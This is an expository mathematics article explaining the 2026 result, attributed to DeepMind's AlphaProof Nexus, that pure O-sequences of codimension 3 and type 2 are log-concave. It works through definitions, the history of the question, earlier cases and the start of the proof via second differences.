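# The log-concavity of pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2, proved by AlphaProof Nexus

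## What the question asks

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its proof-search system, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled a question about Hilbert functions that had been open for about fifteen years by the team's count. The theorem, stated in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), is that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is log-concave. Such a sequence starts from two different monomials of the same degree in three variables and counts, degree by degree, the monomials that divide at least one of them. Log-concave means that the square of each count is at least the product of the counts on either side of it.

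A monomial here is a product of powers of the variables x, y and z with no number in front, such as xy²z². Its degree is the sum of its exponents, which is 5 for xy²z². The pair xy²z² and x³yz, both of degree 5, is enough to illustrate nearly all the other terms.

### From two monomials to a list of numbers

The exponents determine the monomial, so x^a y^b z^c can be written as the triple (a, b, c), called its exponent vector. The two monomials in the example become (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1). One vector is below another if each of its coordinates is at most the corresponding coordinate of the other, which means that the first monomial divides the second. The vector (2, 1, 0), which stands for x²y, is below (3, 1, 1) but not below (1, 2, 2), because its first coordinate is too big. The vector (2, 2, 0) is below neither.

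An order ideal is a finite set of monomials that contains every divisor of each of its members. It is closed downwards, unlike an ideal in algebra, which is closed under multiplication and so extends upwards without end. *On the shape of a pure O-sequence* (Boij, Migliore and colleagues, 2010) explains that the term comes from order theory, where it applies to any partially ordered set.

The simplest order ideal consists of all the divisors of one monomial. It is called a box because the divisors' exponent vectors fill a rectangular block of grid points. The box of xy²z² has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 members, since the exponent of x can be 0 or 1 and the other two exponents can each be 0, 1 or 2. The box of x³yz has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 members. The two boxes overlap in the 8 divisors of xyz, so together they hold 18 + 16 − 8 = 26 monomials, which form the order ideal of the example.

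A member of an order ideal is maximal if it divides no other member. In the example, only xy²z² and x³yz are maximal. An order ideal is pure if all its maximal monomials have the same degree, which is called the socle degree e. The type t is the number of maximal monomials, and the codimension r is the number of variables that occur. The example is pure, with e = 5, t = 2 and r = 3. The third column below gives the number of its 26 monomials in each degree.

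| Degree | Monomials | Count | Count squared | Product of the two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 | 9 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| 2 | x², xy, xz, y², yz, z² | 6 | 36 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 3 | x³, x²y, x²z, xyz, xy², xz², y²z, yz² | 8 | 64 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| 4 | x³y, x³z, x²yz, xy²z, xyz², y²z² | 6 | 36 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| 5 | x³yz, xy²z² | 2 | | |

The list 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2 is a pure O-sequence, meaning that it gives the number of monomials in each degree from 0 to e of some pure order ideal. The overlap count produces the same list degree by degree. The box of xy²z² contributes 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1, and the box of x³yz contributes 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1. Subtracting the shared 1, 3, 3, 1 from their sum leaves 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2.

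All three parameters can be read from the list. The entry in degree 1 is the codimension. The last entry is the type, because the maximal monomials in a pure order ideal are exactly those of top degree. The last entry's degree is the socle degree.

A list is log-concave if the square of each inner term is at least the product of its two neighbours. The last two columns of the table show this test for degrees 1 to 4, and the example passes by a wide margin each time, but it is only one case. A computer can quickly check all 210 pairs of the 21 monomials of degree 5 in three variables, but the theorem covers every e, and e has no upper limit.

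The purity condition is necessary because log-concavity can fail when the maximal monomials have different degrees. For example, x⁴ and yz are two maximal monomials in three variables, with degrees 4 and 2. Counting their divisors by degree gives the list 1, 3, 2, 1, 1, which is not log-concave because in degree 3 the square is 1 and the product of the neighbours is 2 × 1 = 2.

### Log-concave and unimodal

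The name "log-concave" comes from taking logarithms. For positive numbers, the condition h(i)² ≥ h(i−1) · h(i+1) holds exactly when log h(i) is at least the average of the logarithms on either side, so that the plotted logarithms never bend upwards. Dividing gives a form that is easier to picture:

h(i+1) / h(i) ≤ h(i) / h(i−1).

The ratio of each entry to the one before it can only stay the same or shrink as the degree increases. In the example, the ratios are 3, 2, 4/3, 3/4 and 1/3.

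A positive log-concave list also has an older and weaker property, unimodality, which means that it never rises again once it has fallen. This follows because its growth factor cannot climb back above 1 after dropping below it. The list must be positive for this to hold. *Unimodal Polynomials and Lattice Walk Enumeration with Experimental Mathematics* (2018) gives the example 1, 0, 0, 1, which meets the log-concavity inequality but falls and rises again. Pure O-sequences contain no zeros, because removing one variable at a time from a maximal monomial produces a divisor in every degree down to 0.

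A unimodal list need not be log-concave. The list 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 rises to 2 and then falls, so it is unimodal. It is not log-concave, because the square of the entry in degree 1 is 1, which is less than the product of its neighbours, 2. Its entries are the coefficients of a q-binomial coefficient, a polynomial version of the binomial coefficient. *Unimodality, log-concavity, real-rootedness and beyond* (2014) uses the coefficient lists of these polynomials as its example of unimodal lists that are not log-concave.

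That list is not a pure O-sequence, since one variable cannot produce two monomials of degree 2. Pure O-sequences can fail in the same way, though. Zanello (2022), in *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences*, constructed a family in three variables with four maximal monomials. Its member of socle degree 12 comes from x⁴y⁴z⁴, x¹⁰yz, xy¹⁰z and xyz¹⁰, and the counts are

1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 30, 27, 22, 18, 12, 4.

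The list rises to 30 and falls from there on, but it is not log-concave. The entry in degree 9 is 22, and its square, 484, is 2 less than the product of its neighbours, 27 × 18 = 486.

The failure occurs because the sum of two log-concave lists need not be log-concave, which also makes the question about two monomials hard. In degrees 8, 9 and 10, the first monomial contributes 15, 10, 6, which is log-concave because 10² = 100 is at least 15 × 6 = 90. The other three monomials together add 12, 12, 12 beyond what the first already covers, and a constant list is also log-concave. The sum is 27, 22, 18, which is not log-concave because 22² = 484 is less than 27 × 18 = 486. A single monomial always gives a log-concave list, but two monomials already involve an addition. Boij and colleagues had proved that two monomials in three variables always give a unimodal list. Zanello's published question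 was whether the list must also be log-concave.

### The same list from an algebra

Most of the literature states this in terms of rings, which is where the theorem's vocabulary (codimension, type, socle degree) comes from. The translation starts with the monomials that are not in the order ideal. Every multiple of a missing monomial is also missing, because an order ideal contains all divisors of its members. The missing monomials therefore span an ideal I in the ordinary algebraic sense, a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial.

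Finding generators for I takes a few lines. A monomial x^a y^b z^c is missing from the example if it fails to divide xy²z² and also fails to divide x³yz. The first failure means a ≥ 2 or b ≥ 3 or c ≥ 3; the second means a ≥ 4 or b ≥ 2 or c ≥ 2. Pairing each condition of the first group with each of the second gives nine combinations, and four of them are redundant (b ≥ 3 together with a ≥ 4, for instance, describes multiples of y³, which another pair already covers). Five generators remain:

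x⁴, y³, z³, x²y², x²z².

Given a field k, a number system with division such as the rational numbers, we can form the quotient A = k[x, y, z]/I. To compute in A, we multiply polynomials as usual and replace every monomial in I by zero. For example, x times y²z² is xy²z², which is not in I, while x² times y² is 0. The 26 monomials of the order ideal form a basis of A. Algebraists call such a quotient Artinian if its dimension is finite, and monomial if monomials generate I. The Hilbert function of A lists the dimensions of its degree parts. The monomials of degree d in the order ideal form a basis of the degree d part, so the Hilbert function is again 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2.

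The socle of A consists of the elements that become zero when multiplied by any variable. The monomial xy²z² is in the socle because multiplying it by x gives a multiple of x²y², by y a multiple of y³, and by z a multiple of z³, all of which are zero in A. Similarly, x³yz is in the socle because multiplying it by x, y and z gives multiples of x⁴, x²y² and x²z². The monomial x²yz is not in the socle, because multiplying it by x gives x³yz, which is not zero in A. Multiplication by a variable sends different monomials to different monomials or to zero, so the terms of a sum cannot cancel one another, and a sum is in the socle only if each of its terms is. The two maximal monomials therefore form a basis of the socle. Both have degree 5, so A is a level algebra, meaning that its socle lies in a single degree.

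The argument is the same for any order ideal, and it yields a dictionary that Migliore, Nagel and Zanello (2012), in *Pure O-sequences*, set out in general:

| Counting monomials | Algebra |
|---|---|
| finite order ideal | basis of a monomial Artinian algebra A = k[x, y, z]/I |
| monomials outside it | basis of the ideal I |
| number of monomials in degree d | value of the Hilbert function at d |
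| maximal monomials | basis of the socle |
| pure | level |
| number of maximal monomials | type, the dimension of the socle |
| number of variables that occur | codimension |

The monomials x⁴ and yz form an impure pair because their degrees differ. The corresponding algebra has socle elements in degrees 4 and 2, so it is not level.

The list doesn't depend on the field k, because the same monomials form a basis of A over every field. Multiplication by a fixed polynomial such as x + y + z can still behave differently in A when k has positive characteristic, meaning that adding 1 to itself some number of times gives 0, and some theorems about these algebras hold only in characteristic zero. But Boij and colleagues conclude that a numerical fact about pure O-sequences proved over one field holds over all of them.

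The theorem concerns only level algebras that come from monomials. In the general construction, which Zanello describes with the method of inverse systems, t homogeneous polynomials of degree e replace the t monomials, and their partial derivatives replace the divisors. The Hilbert function then records the dimension of the space that the derivatives span in each degree. The monomial case is a special case, because the derivatives of a monomial are its divisors up to constant factors. The general construction allows Hilbert functions that t monomials of degree e cannot produce. For example, over the rational numbers, the single polynomial xy + z² has first derivatives y, x and 2z, which gives the list 1, 3, 1. No single monomial of degree 2 can produce that list, since it involves at most two variables.

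### Why it counts as algebraic geometry

Tsoukalas and colleagues report the theorem under the heading of algebraic geometry, although it is about counting divisors. The two subjects are connected by the Hilbert function, which geometers use to measure projective varieties, the shapes that homogeneous polynomial equations define in projective space. For a variety X, the value of the Hilbert function at d is the dimension of the space of homogeneous polynomials of degree d, where two polynomials count as the same if their difference vanishes on all of X. For large d, this value is given by a polynomial in d whose degree is the dimension of X.

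The twisted cubic, a curve in three-dimensional projective space, has the Hilbert function 1, 4, 7, 10, …. A general plane meets the curve in three points that do not lie on a line, and their Hilbert function is 1, 3, 3, 3, …, the list of differences between successive entries of the first. If we add a linear equation that misses all three points, no points remain, but the equations still define a nonzero algebra, with Hilbert function 1, 2 and total dimension 3. Such an algebra is called an Artinian reduction of the variety. *Liaison and Related Topics* gives the general rule that if a variety X has dimension n and is arithmetically Cohen–Macaulay, a standard condition on its ring, then taking differences n + 1 times turns the Hilbert function of X into that of its Artinian reduction. Taking running sums n + 1 times recovers the original function from this finite list.

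A standard technique called distraction, which Boij and colleagues use, turns an order ideal of monomials into a finite set of points. In the running example, the 26 exponent vectors can serve as the points, in ordinary space with rational coordinates. Polynomials of degree at most d, regarded as functions on those points, form a space of dimension 1, 4, 10, 18, 24 and 26 for d = 0 to 5, and the differences are 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2. For d = 3, there are 20 monomials of degree at most 3 in three variables. The cubics y(y−1)(y−2) and z(z−1)(z−2) vanish at all 26 points because no exponent of y or z in the set exceeds 2. Every polynomial of degree at most 3 that vanishes on the set is a combination of these two, so the dimension is 20 − 2 = 18. For point sets of this kind, log-concavity limits how fast the dimension can grow with d.

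The monograph by Boij and colleagues has primary subject codes in commutative algebra, combinatorics and order theory, and its only algebraic geometry code is among the secondary ones. The theorem can be stated without geometry, and its proof works entirely with counts of exponent vectors.

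## Where the question came from and which cases were already settled

Pure O-sequences came out of the study of matroids. Boij and colleagues trace them to Richard Stanley's 1977 paper *Cohen–Macaulay Complexes*, which also began the theory of level algebras. For decades the main question about their shape was whether they are unimodal. Log-concavity became a topic of its own only in 2022, which matters when judging how long the question about two monomials in three variables was open.

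### Stanley's conjecture about matroids

A matroid is an abstract model of linear independence. It consists of a finite set of points and a family of subsets, called the independent sets. Every subset of an independent set must be independent, and within any subset of the points, all maximal independent sets must have the same size. For example, take three red points and two blue ones, and let a set be independent if it contains at most one point of each colour. The independent sets are the empty set, the 5 single points and the 6 red–blue pairs.

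The counts 1, 5, 6 form the matroid's f-vector. Its h-vector carries the same information in another form. If f(i) is the number of independent sets with i points, and d is the largest such i, then the h-vector lists the coefficients of the sum of f(i) · qⁱ(1 − q)ᵈ⁻ⁱ over all i from 0 to d. In the example d is 2, and the sum is

(1 − q)² + 5q(1 − q) + 6q² = 1 + 3q + 2q².

So the h-vector is 1, 3, 2. The monomials xy and xz produce the same sequence, since their divisors are 1 in degree 0, x, y and z in degree 1, and xy and xz in degree 2. The h-vector of this matroid is therefore a pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2.

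Stanley conjectured that the h-vector of every matroid is a pure O-sequence. Migliore and colleagues explain the standard fact that each matroid has an associated ring, and that cutting this ring down to finite dimension gives a level algebra whose Hilbert function is the h-vector. This algebra is usually far from monomial, but the conjecture is that some monomial level algebra has the same Hilbert function. By 2012 Hà, Stokes and Zanello had proved the conjecture for matroids whose independent sets have at most three points, and Migliore and colleagues still described the general case as open.

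If the conjecture is true, any property that all pure O-sequences share must also hold for matroid h-vectors. Pure O-sequences need not be unimodal. Stanley's 1977 paper contains the counterexample (1, 505, 2065, 3395, 3325, 3493), which falls and then rises again. But in 1989 Hibi proved that every pure O-sequence satisfies h(i) ≤ h(j) whenever i ≤ j ≤ e − i, where e is the socle degree. The sequence therefore cannot fall in its first half, and each entry there is at most its mirror image in the second half. In 2005 Hausel strengthened this by showing that the first differences in the first half, Δh(i) = h(i) − h(i−1), are the start of the Hilbert function of some algebra.

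Neither theorem constrains the second half of the sequence much, so later papers study which combinations of codimension and type guarantee that it is well behaved.

### What the memoir proved about two monomials

The monograph by Boij and colleagues, a preprint from March 2010 that the American Mathematical Society published in 2012, has a chapter on type 2 in three variables, which begins with an exact formula for the sequences. Two different monomials of the same degree in three variables can always be ordered so that the second has the larger exponent in only one variable. The divisors of the second monomial that do not divide the first are those whose exponent in that variable exceeds the first monomial's. They form a smaller box, shifted upwards in degree.

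For xy²z² and x³yz, the second monomial is larger only in x, and the new divisors are x² times the divisors of xyz:

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of xy²z² | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| x² times the box of xyz | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Every sequence that the 2026 theorem covers has had an explicit description since 2010. Log-concavity is therefore an inequality between known expressions, and the difficulty is proving it for all exponents at once.

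The chapter's main theorem is about the weak Lefschetz property. Let A be the algebra of the two monomials, and write Aᵢ for its part of degree i. Multiplying by a linear form L, such as x + y + z, sends Aᵢ into Aᵢ₊₁. The algebra has the weak Lefschetz property if, for some L, every one of these maps is injective (it sends only zero to zero) or surjective (it reaches everything in the next degree). Boij and colleagues proved that every algebra from two monomials of equal degree in three variables has this property over a field of characteristic zero.

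Unimodality follows. Suppose that multiplication by L maps Aᵢ onto Aᵢ₊₁. Every element of degree i + 2 is a sum of variables times elements of degree i + 1, and each of those elements is L times an element of degree i. The original element is therefore L times an element of degree i + 1, so the next map is surjective too, and so are all later ones. Every map before the first surjective one is injective, so the dimension never falls before that map and never rises from it on.

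The running example shows how to test the property. Its algebra is k[x, y, z] modulo x⁴, y³, z³, x²y² and x²z², with Hilbert function 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2. To see what multiplication by x + y + z misses, set x + y + z to zero, which means replacing z by −x − y. This leaves polynomials in x and y modulo

x⁴, y³, (x + y)³, x²y², x²(x + y)².

In degrees 0, 1 and 2 there are no relations, so the remaining dimensions are 1, 2 and 3. Degree 3 has four monomials and two independent relations, which leaves 2. These are exactly the increases from 1 to 3 to 6 to 8, so the maps up to degree 3 are injective. In degree 4 nothing is left. The relations include x⁴, x²y², xy³ and y⁴, and the only other monomial, x³y, vanishes because

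x²(x + y)² − x⁴ − x²y² = 2x³y.

The map from degree 3 to degree 4 is therefore surjective, and the one from degree 4 to degree 5 must be as well.

Migliore and colleagues call the general proof "surprisingly long and intricate". It uses modules over polynomials in two variables, where powers of x + y appear, and relies on certain matrices of binomial coefficients having a nonzero determinant. These determinants are nonzero integers, but they become zero in characteristic p if the prime p divides them. A smaller example shows that the property can fail in characteristic 2. In the algebra of the single monomial xyz, the squares x², y² and z² are zero, so L = x + y + z satisfies L² = 2(xy + xz + yz), which is zero when 2 = 0 in the field. Multiplication by L from degree 1 to degree 2 then sends L to zero, so it is not injective. Since both spaces have dimension 3, it is not surjective either.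 Other choices of L fail in the same way.

The counts of monomials do not depend on the field, so the unimodality result needs no such restriction.

Boij and colleagues also found exactly which pairs (r, t) of codimension and type guarantee the weak Lefschetz property for monomial level algebras in characteristic zero. These are the pairs with r ≤ 2, the pairs with t = 1, and (3, 2). For every other pair they constructed an algebra without the property, so the method works for two monomials in three variables but does not extend further. Bernadette Boyle proved unimodality for (3, 3) and (4, 2) in 2012 by instead decomposing the order ideals into simpler pieces.

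### Why only the descent remained

The first systematic study of log-concavity began when Chris McDaniel asked which Gorenstein sequences, the Hilbert functions of level algebras of type 1, are log-concave. In *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences*, Iarrobino (2022) proved that every Gorenstein sequence of codimension 3 is log-concave. The proof is short, and half of it carries over to the case of two monomials.

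It starts from the first differences in the first half of the sequence. In codimension 3 these are the start of a Hilbert function in only two variables. Such a function runs 1, 2, 3, … up to some value and never rises again after that. While the differences are still 1, 2, 3, …, the entries are the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, …, which are log-concave. From then on Δh(i+1) ≤ Δh(i), and so

h(i)² ≥ h(i)² − Δh(i)² = h(i−1) · (h(i) + Δh(i)) ≥ h(i−1) · (h(i) + Δh(i+1)) = h(i−1) · h(i+1).

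The equality in the middle follows from factoring the difference of two squares and using h(i) − Δh(i) = h(i−1). A Gorenstein sequence is symmetric, so the second half needs no separate proof.

A pure O-sequence of type 2 has no such symmetry, since it begins with 1 and ends with 2. But Hausel's theorem gives the same condition on the differences in the first half. Zanello concludes that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and any type is log-concave throughout its first half. For type 2, the weak Lefschetz property extends the condition as far as the peak. At the peak, the inequality holds automatically because neither neighbour is larger.

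The remaining case is the descent. If each drop is at least as large as the one before, the inequality holds there too, because h(i) is then at least the average of its neighbours. It can fail only where the drops get smaller, which they often do. For instance, the box of x²y²z² ends with 7, 6, 3, 1, where the last drop is smaller than the one before it. For a level algebra, the weak Lefschetz property implies that the sequence keeps falling strictly once it has started to fall, but it doesn't limit how quickly the drops may shrink.

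Other good properties of two monomials in three variables, such as unimodality, were not enough to infer log-concavity. In four variables, two monomials still always give a unimodal sequence by Boyle's theorem, but Zanello constructed pairs whose sequences are not log-concave. Zanello also pointed out that a positive answer for (3, 2) would give a new proof of unimodality in that case. The 2026 proof does this by counting exponent vectors, without choosing a field.

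### The cases known before May 2026

Zanello studied which pairs (r, t) force log-concavity, both for pure O-sequences and for all level Hilbert functions. Pure O-sequences are the level Hilbert functions that come from monomials, so a positive result for level functions covers them too, and any counterexample among them also settles the level case. The table shows what was known before the DeepMind result, omitting codimension 1, where the only possible sequence is 1, 1, …, 1.

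| Codimension r | Type t | Pure O-sequences | All level Hilbert functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | always log-concave, by Iarrobino | always log-concave, by Iarrobino |
| 3 | 1 | always log-concave, by Zanello | always log-concave, by Iarrobino |
| **3** | **2** | **open, according to Zanello** | **open, according to Zanello** |
| 3 | 3 | open, according to Zanello | can fail, by Zanello |
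| 3 | 4 | can fail, by Zanello | can fail, by Zanello |
| 3 | 5 or more | can fail for t = 14 and t = 37, from non-unimodal examples that Boij and colleagues report; Zanello conjectures failure for all large t | can fail, by Zanello |
| 4 | 1 | always log-concave, by Zanello | can fail, by Iarrobino |
| 5 or more | 1 | always log-concave, by Zanello | can fail, from older non-unimodal examples that Zanello cites |
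| 4 or more | 2 to r + 1 | can fail, by Zanello | can fail, by Zanello |
| 4 or more | r + 2 or more | no general result; Zanello conjectures failure for all large t | can fail, by Zanello |

The positive entries have short proofs. In codimension 2, a level sequence rises by 1 at each step up to some value, and after that its drops never get smaller. Each entry is therefore at least the average of its neighbours, which is more than log-concavity requires. For type 1 in any number of variables, the counts for a monomial with exponents a, b, c, … are the coefficients of the product

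(1 + q + … + qᵃ)(1 + q + … + qᵇ)(1 + q + … + qᶜ)⋯

Each factor's coefficients are all equal, so it is log-concave, and a product of log-concave polynomials with positive coefficients is also log-concave. With two monomials, the counts are no longer the coefficients of a single product of this kind.

Iarrobino's argument for Gorenstein sequences does not extend beyond codimension 3 because in codimension 4 the differences form a Hilbert function in three variables, which can rise again after it has dropped. One of Iarrobino's sequences has the differences 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 7, 8, and the rise from 7 to 8 breaks log-concavity.

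Most of Zanello's counterexamples use one fact about triangular numbers: adding the same constant to three consecutive triangular numbers gives a log-concave sequence exactly when the constant is at most the middle number. In the example with four monomials in three variables, the first monomial contributes 15, 10, 6 and the other three together add 12 to each term. Since 12 is greater than 10, the result is not log-concave.

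General polynomials can do this with fewer generators. The derivatives of a sum of m high powers of general linear forms span a space of dimension m in many consecutive degrees. With m = 6, two such polynomials give dimension 12, which is why log-concavity for level functions fails at type 3.

For type 2, only one further polynomial is available, and 6 is below the threshold of 10. A larger m does not help, because near the end of the sequence the polynomial contributes the full m only in degrees where the triangular number from the first polynomial is at least m. In any three consecutive such degrees, the middle triangular number is larger than m, so the sum stays log-concave there. With a fourth variable w, one extra monomial is enough. For large N, xᴺy⁴z⁴w⁴ contributes up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which exceeds the threshold of 105 in those degrees.

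This explains why Zanello's method could not produce a counterexample for (3, 2), but it does not prove that none exists. The paper ends with a list of problems, and the first is the question that AlphaProof Nexus later answered: "Are all pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2 log-concave?" Zanello describes it as "perhaps the main case left open" for pure O-sequences. For level functions in general, (3, 2) is the only pair left undecided. Zanello did not predict the answer for pure O-sequences, although the next problem, about large types, includes a prediction.

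### How old the question is

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe this as a well-known question that had been open for about 15 years. Counting back from May 2026 gives 2011, which falls between the preprint and the publication of the memoir by Boij and colleagues. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite the memoir for studying the shape of these sequences, and Zanello for the open case.

The memoir, however, does not include this question. In its closing chapter, Boij and colleagues ask whether all pure O-sequences of type 2, in any number of variables, are unimodal, and which types force unimodality in codimension 3. The chapter mentions log-concavity only for matroids. They ask whether the f-vectors of matroids are unimodal or even log-concave, a problem from a list that Stanley published in 2000, and add the same question for h-vectors. Some matroid h-vectors, such as 1, 3, 2, are pure O-sequences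 of codimension 3 and type 2, so the matroid problem overlaps with the later question, but it does not cover arbitrary pairs of monomials.

The question appears in the two papers from 2022. Iarrobino recalls the memoir's formula for codimension 3 and type 2 and writes that "it remains to see if these sequences are log-concave". The acknowledgments credit Juan Migliore, one of the memoir's five authors, with asking about log-concavity for low types in codimension 3. The question may well have started with him, and he had worked on these sequences since before 2010.

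It is less clear which paper first put the question in writing. Iarrobino's preprint dates from July 2022 and Zanello's from October 2022, but Iarrobino's sentence about what remains to be seen appears in a May 2023 revision that already cites Zanello. Zanello also remarks that log-concavity had received little attention before Iarrobino's paper, despite the large literature on these Hilbert functions.

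Going by these texts, the question dates from 2022, when two specialists in these Hilbert functions wrote it down, just under four years before the DeepMind team announced its proof. One of the two had settled many of the neighbouring cases but could not settle this one. The figure of fifteen years fits the date of the memoir's formula and its proof of unimodality, after which anyone could have asked about log-concavity, but it is misleading if it suggests fifteen years of failed attempts.

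## First half of the proof: reducing the problem to second differences

The 2026 proof needs only one part of the memoir by Boij and colleagues, the description of the divisors as a box plus a smaller, shifted box. It does not use the weak Lefschetz property. Tsoukalas and colleagues use this description to reduce the problem to two inequalities between the counts and their differences, which they then prove in five cases. The reduction requires no algebra harder than multiplying out brackets.

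### One monomial gives a product

Choosing a divisor of x^α y^β z^γ means choosing one exponent for each variable, which is why the counts for a single monomial are the coefficients of

(1 + q + … + q^α)(1 + q + … + q^β)(1 + q + … + q^γ).

For xy²z² this is (1 + q)(1 + q + q²)². The square has coefficients 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Multiplying by 1 + q adds this list to a copy of itself shifted by one place, which gives 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1.

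These counts are log-concave by a rule about products of log-concave polynomials, which *On multiple and infinite log-concavity* (2014) attributes to Hoggar. The rule is not obvious, because each coefficient of a product is a sum. *Ooms spectra of Frobenius maximal parabolics* (Coll, 2026) gives a short proof using determinants.

Take a log-concave list f with no zeros between its positive entries, and extend it by zeros on both sides. Its growth ratios never increase, and it follows that

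f(t + p) · f(t + r) ≥ f(t) · f(t + p + r)

for all positive whole numbers p and r. In other words, moving two positions closer together without changing their sum cannot make the product of the entries smaller. Now write f into an infinite matrix with f(j − i) in row i and column j, so that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Any two rows and two columns pick out a 2 × 2 determinant, which equals the left side of the inequality minus the right side for some t, p and r. None of these determinants is negative.

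Multiplying two polynomials corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The Cauchy–Binet formula writes every 2 × 2 determinant of a matrix product as a sum of terms, each a 2 × 2 determinant of the first matrix times one of the second. The 2 × 2 determinants of the product are therefore not negative either. Those from neighbouring rows and columns are h(d)² − h(d−1) · h(d+1), so the product is log-concave.

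For example, (1 + q)(1 + q + q²) has coefficients 1, 2, 2, 1. In degree 1, the square of the coefficient exceeds the product of its neighbours by 2² − 1 × 2 = 2, and the Cauchy–Binet formula expands this difference as 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1.

### Two monomials give a sum

The sum of two log-concave lists need not be log-concave. For example, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 4 are both log-concave, but their sum, 2, 3, 5, is not, because 3² = 9 is less than 2 × 5 = 10.

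The growth ratio of a sum of two lists is the average of their growth ratios, weighted by their current entries. Here the constant list has ratio 1 and the doubling list has ratio 2. Both lists start at 1, so the first average is 3/2. After one step, the doubling list's entry is twice as large as the constant list's, so its ratio gets twice the weight and the average rises to 5/3, even though neither list's own ratio has changed.

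The same thing happens on the descent in Zanello's example with four monomials, where the sequences 15, 10, 6 and 12, 12, 12 add up to 27, 22, 18. The constant sequence makes up 44% of the total at the first of these degrees and 55% at the second, so the total falls by a slightly smaller proportion at the second step than at the first.

Second differences are easier to handle because Δ²(f + g) = Δ²f + Δ²g. The proof therefore splits the count into two boxes, bounds the second difference of each, and then deduces log-concavity from the result.

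### Splitting the divisors into two boxes

Let m₁ and m₂ be the exponent vectors of two different monomials of degree e. The three differences m₁(i) − m₂(i) add up to zero, because both vectors have the same sum, and they are not all zero. So at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative. The third can share a sign with at most one of them, so one sign occurs exactly once. We can assume that this is the negative sign, swapping the monomials if necessary. Then m₂ is larger than m₁ in exactly one coordinate, which we call x, and no larger in the other two. With four variables this argument can fail, because two differences can be positive and two negative.

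Next, let c = m₁(x) + 1. A vector below m₂ automatically respects the bounds of m₁ in the other two coordinates, so the extra divisors in the memoir's formula are those whose x-coordinate is at least c. Subtracting c from that coordinate turns them into the vectors below

M_red = m₂ with its x-coordinate reduced by c,

and every vector below M_red arises from exactly one of them. The reduced coordinate is m₂(x) − m₁(x) − 1, which is at least 0 because m₂(x) is larger than m₁(x). The subtraction lowers every degree by c, so M_red has degree e − c.

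Writing H(d) for the number of monomials of degree d in the order ideal, we get

H(d) = f(d) + g(d),

where f is the count h for the box of m₁, and g is the count for the box of M_red, shifted up by c. That is, g(d) is 0 for d < c and equals the count for M_red in degree d − c from there on.

In the running example, m₁ = (1, 2, 2), m₂ = (3, 1, 1), c = 2 and M_red = (1, 1, 1), so the memoir's formula gives f = (1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1) and g = (0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 1).

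The order of the monomials matters. If we start from (3, 1, 1) instead, the extra divisors are the ten divisors of xy²z² that are divisible by y² or z². They form an L-shaped block, whose count differs from that of a single box.

### Log-concavity in terms of differences

As before, ΔH(d) stands for the first difference H(d) − H(d−1). The second difference Δ²H(d) is ΔH(d) − ΔH(d−1). Entries before degree 0 count as zero. By these definitions,

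H(d) = H(d−1) + ΔH(d),

H(d+1) = H(d) + ΔH(d+1) = H(d−1) + 2ΔH(d) + Δ²H(d+1).

To keep the algebra short, write h for H(d−1), s for ΔH(d) and w for Δ²H(d+1). Then the three entries in the log-concavity inequality are h, h + s and h + 2s + w, and

(h + s)² − h(h + 2s + w) = h² + 2hs + s² − h² − 2hs − hw = s² − hw.

In the original notation, this is the identity on which the whole proof rests:

H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1) = (ΔH(d))² − H(d−1) · Δ²H(d+1).

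The two sides agree in every inner degree of the running example:

| d | H(d−1), H(d), H(d+1) | Left side | ΔH(d) | Δ²H(d+1) | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 × 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 8 | 36 − 24 = 12 | 3 | −1 | 9 + 3 × 1 = 12 |
| 3 | 6, 8, 6 | 64 − 36 = 28 | 2 | −4 | 4 + 6 × 4 = 28 |
| 4 | 8, 6, 2 | 36 − 16 = 20 | −2 | −2 | 4 + 8 × 2 = 20 |

If Δ²H(d+1) is zero or negative, the right side cannot be negative and log-concavity holds in degree d. If it is positive, log-concavity holds there only if the sequence is rising or falling steeply enough for (ΔH(d))² to offset the term containing Δ²H(d+1). Iarrobino's argument for the first half of a Gorenstein sequence uses the same algebra, but in that case the second difference is at most zero after the initial run of triangular numbers.

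The identity also proves Zanello's fact about triangular numbers. The list 15, 10, 6 falls by 5 and then by 4, so its second difference is 1. Adding a constant a to all three entries doesn't change the differences, but it raises the first entry to 15 + a. The right side of the identity becomes 25 − (15 + a), which is at least zero exactly when a is at most 10, the middle entry of the original list. The same argument works in general because n² minus the triangular number n(n + 1)/2 is n(n − 1)/2, the previous triangular number. In the example with four monomials, a is 12 and the right side is 25 − 27 = −2, so that list misses log-concavity by 2.

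### The second difference of a box

It remains to find out how large Δ²H can be, and since H = f + g, this is a question about single boxes. In terms of coefficients, multiplying a polynomial by 1 − q takes first differences, because the new coefficient in degree t is the old one minus its predecessor. Each factor of the polynomial for one monomial is a geometric sum:

1 + q + … + q^α = (1 − q^(α+1)) / (1 − q).

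The three factors together put (1 − q)³ in the denominator. Taking differences twice cancels two of these, so the second differences of the box counts are the coefficients of

(1 − q^(α+1))(1 − q^(β+1))(1 − q^(γ+1)) / (1 − q).

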